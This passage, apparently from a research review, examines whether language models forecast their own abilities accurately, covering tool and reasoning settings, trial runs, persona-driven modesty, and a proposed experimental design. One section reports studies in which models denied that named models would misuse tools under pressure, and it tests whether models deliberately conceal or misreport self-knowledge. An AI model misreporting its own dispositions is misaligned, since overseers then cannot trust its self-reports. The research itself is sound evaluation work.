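A model's self-report can describe its predecessors' abilities instead of its own. Most of the text about AI in its training data describes earlier models, because people could not write about the new model's abilities before it existed. If the new model can do something its predecessors could not, a self-report based on this text will be out of date. The Mistral models that said they couldn't process images may be an example.

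Better models also don't improve evenly. In *HumanSightBench*, the tested models' counting accuracy ranged only from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall accuracy rose. Models with similar overall scores could have quite different strengths. So a model could correctly infer that it sees better than its predecessor and still be wrong about whether it counts better.

The same network can also have different abilities in different settings. A model that can run code should rarely miscount the r's in "strawberry", because counting them takes one short Python command. The correct answer to "Can you count letters reliably?" therefore depends on whether the model has that tool. Reasoning can also change whether a model answers a question. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about misusing tools when reasoning was turned on, but refused when it was turned off.

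Researchers should use the same model version, tools and reasoning setting for the forecasts as for the tasks, and tell the model which tools it will have.

Researchers can also usefully test abilities that a new model has just gained or lost, because text about AI will be out of date on them. A lost ability makes the better test, because confidence about a gained one could also come from training that makes an assistant sound capable. But developers sometimes train a model on descriptions of its own abilities, so researchers would first need to know whether anyone had given the model information about the change.

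### Trial runs before the rating

A model that works through a problem before estimating its chance of success can learn a good deal from the attempt. Suppose it always solves half of a set of problems, always fails the other half, and can check its answers. If it may reason first, it can attempt each problem, check the result, and give 100% or 0%. Its estimates will perfectly separate the problems it can solve from those it can't, even if it knew nothing about its abilities in advance. An outside observer who read the same reasoning could do as well.

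Turning reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did, makes this harder. Kim and Moon also asked about kinds of task instead of single questions, which makes a trial run less useful. Their results suggest how much a trial can add. As with the open models, the probabilities that two proprietary models gave to their own answers followed their particular strengths better than their stated forecasts did:

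| Partial correlation with the model's accuracy | Stated forecast | Answer probability, five questions of each kind | Answer probability, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The figures for a single model are rough because there were only 11 kinds of task. The pattern also held for image quality. Across 16 models, a model's own answer probabilities had an average partial correlation of 0.23 with how much accuracy it lost at lower resolutions. Other models' probabilities had a correlation of −0.01 with that loss, so the relationship was specific to the model.

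Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate the same average, even without knowing the right answers. Using it would count as privileged access only compared with an observer who sees only text.

Turning off written reasoning doesn't always stop a model from attempting the task before it makes a forecast, because it can work out a short answer internally. Binder's models may have predicted a letter of their answers this way. Researchers can use problems too long for the model to solve internally. They can also let an outside predictor see one or more attempts and test whether the model's forecast is still better. Forecasts made after an attempt are worth collecting too, since a developer may care only whether they are accurate. But they measure something different from forecasts made in advance, so researchers should report the two separately.

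### Modesty and personas

Developers train assistants to speak in a certain way, which can change the numbers they report without changing what they know. If a model's honest estimate for a task is q and its training makes it report q − b, its average confidence will be too low by b, but it will still put the tasks in the right order. In Kim and Moon's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated its visual accuracy by 12 points. It may misjudge its ability, or it may have learned to sound modest, and the average error is consistent with both.

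Researchers can easily correct a constant shift by estimating b on some of the tasks and subtracting it on the rest, or by scoring only the order of the forecasts. Neither method helps when the forecasts are right on average but in the wrong order, as GPT-6.1 Terra's were, or when a persona pushes every answer to one end of the scale. If a model always answers that it would never misbehave, all its forecasts are 0% and any information behind them is lost.

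Blandfort and Pawar had this problem when they asked models to forecast how often they would misuse tools under pressure. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.21 when the models only had to choose in which of two situations they would be more likely to misuse tools, and 0.26 when the question was about AI agents in general. When models were shown the exact test questions, they also denied that any other model would misuse tools if the question named that model. The denial was apparently a habit of answering this way about named models, and the knowledge it suppressed was mostly about AI in general.

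Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, which social scientists use for embarrassing questions. Respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, so they can admit to something without anyone knowing. If models had been hiding accurate knowledge of themselves out of embarrassment, this method might have revealed it. It didn't, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of reasonable size. This makes concealment less likely, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

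Researchers could measure a persona's effect directly by asking one model the same questions about its abilities under different instructions, such as to answer as a modest expert, as a proud one, and with no instruction about manner. They would also have to run the tasks under each instruction, because a persona may change how well the model performs. If its performance stayed the same and its forecasts all rose or fell together, the persona would be affecting only how highly the model rated itself overall. If the model also changed which tasks it expected to do best on, it would probably be describing the character it was playing.

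### The seven groups of experiments compared

The table lists the faults most likely to mislead in each group of experiments, and how the results bear on the three explanations.

| Experiments | Main faults | Repeating human text | Repeating text about AI | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting task times | Human times estimated by the models; speed changes with version and reasoning setting | Unlikely in its simplest form | Possible | No clear evidence |
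| Forecasting visual accuracy | No human comparison in the largest study; misleading examples; possible modesty | Does not fit the main error | Fits some errors | No good evidence before solving |
| Rating difficult problems | Human difficulty often guessed; some ratings given after answering | Explains part of the ratings' value | Explains most of it | Small remainder |
| Explaining addition | Newer models may have read the published finding; method may change when a model writes out its working | Likely, but inferred from the wording | Unlikely for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Explanation did not match the traced calculation |
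| Answering or delegating | Human difficulty partly estimated by the tested model; fixed preference for one option | Weak relation remains after controls | Not tested | Possible but weak |
| Planted behaviour and states | Training changes other behaviour; the model may be playing a role | Ruled out for random preferences and injected concepts | Ruled out for the same cases | Some evidence, but not about abilities |
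| This model or AI in general | Disagreements that may be luck; flattering answers about "you" | Seldom tested directly | Explains most forecasts | Small remainder at most |

### A minimal sound design

An experiment on abilities could avoid most of these faults as follows:

1. Fix the model's version, tools, reasoning setting and instructions, and use the same ones for the forecasts and the tasks.
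2. Collect a large pool of questions without looking at the model's results, and have experts check the answers. Test people on the same questions in the same format, and record how hard they expected each question to be as well as whether they got it right.
3. Run the model and several others, including a close relative, many times on every question. Divide the attempts at random into two halves.
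4. Use the first half to find questions on which the model does better or worse than people, and better or worse than other models. Include all these types, and add a random sample of the whole pool.
5. In fresh sessions with no written reasoning, ask the model for its chance of success on each question. Ask the same about an average adult, about AI models in general and about the close relative.
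6. Collect forecasts from outside predictors with the same information. These should include other models and simple statistics based on surface cues, human success and other models' success.
7. Write down the results that each explanation predicts, then score all the forecasts on the second half of the attempts. Measure discrimination on the selected questions and calibration on the random sample, and allow for the noise ceiling.
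8. Train the model to be worse at one skill, such as recognising flags, and repeat the forecasts and the tasks.

The main burden is the number of questions required. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, researchers need about 200 questions on which the model differs from both people and other models. If only 2% of questions qualify, as in the worked example with 1,000 items, the pool has to contain about 10,000. That is feasible, since Kim and Moon used even more.

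Kim and Moon also tested the three models they had trained to forecast their own accuracy, using only pairs of tasks in which the model was better at the task that other models were worse at. A forecast based on other models' results would be wrong for every such pair. The three models picked the right task in 42%, 39% and 63% of these pairs, which is about what guessing would give.
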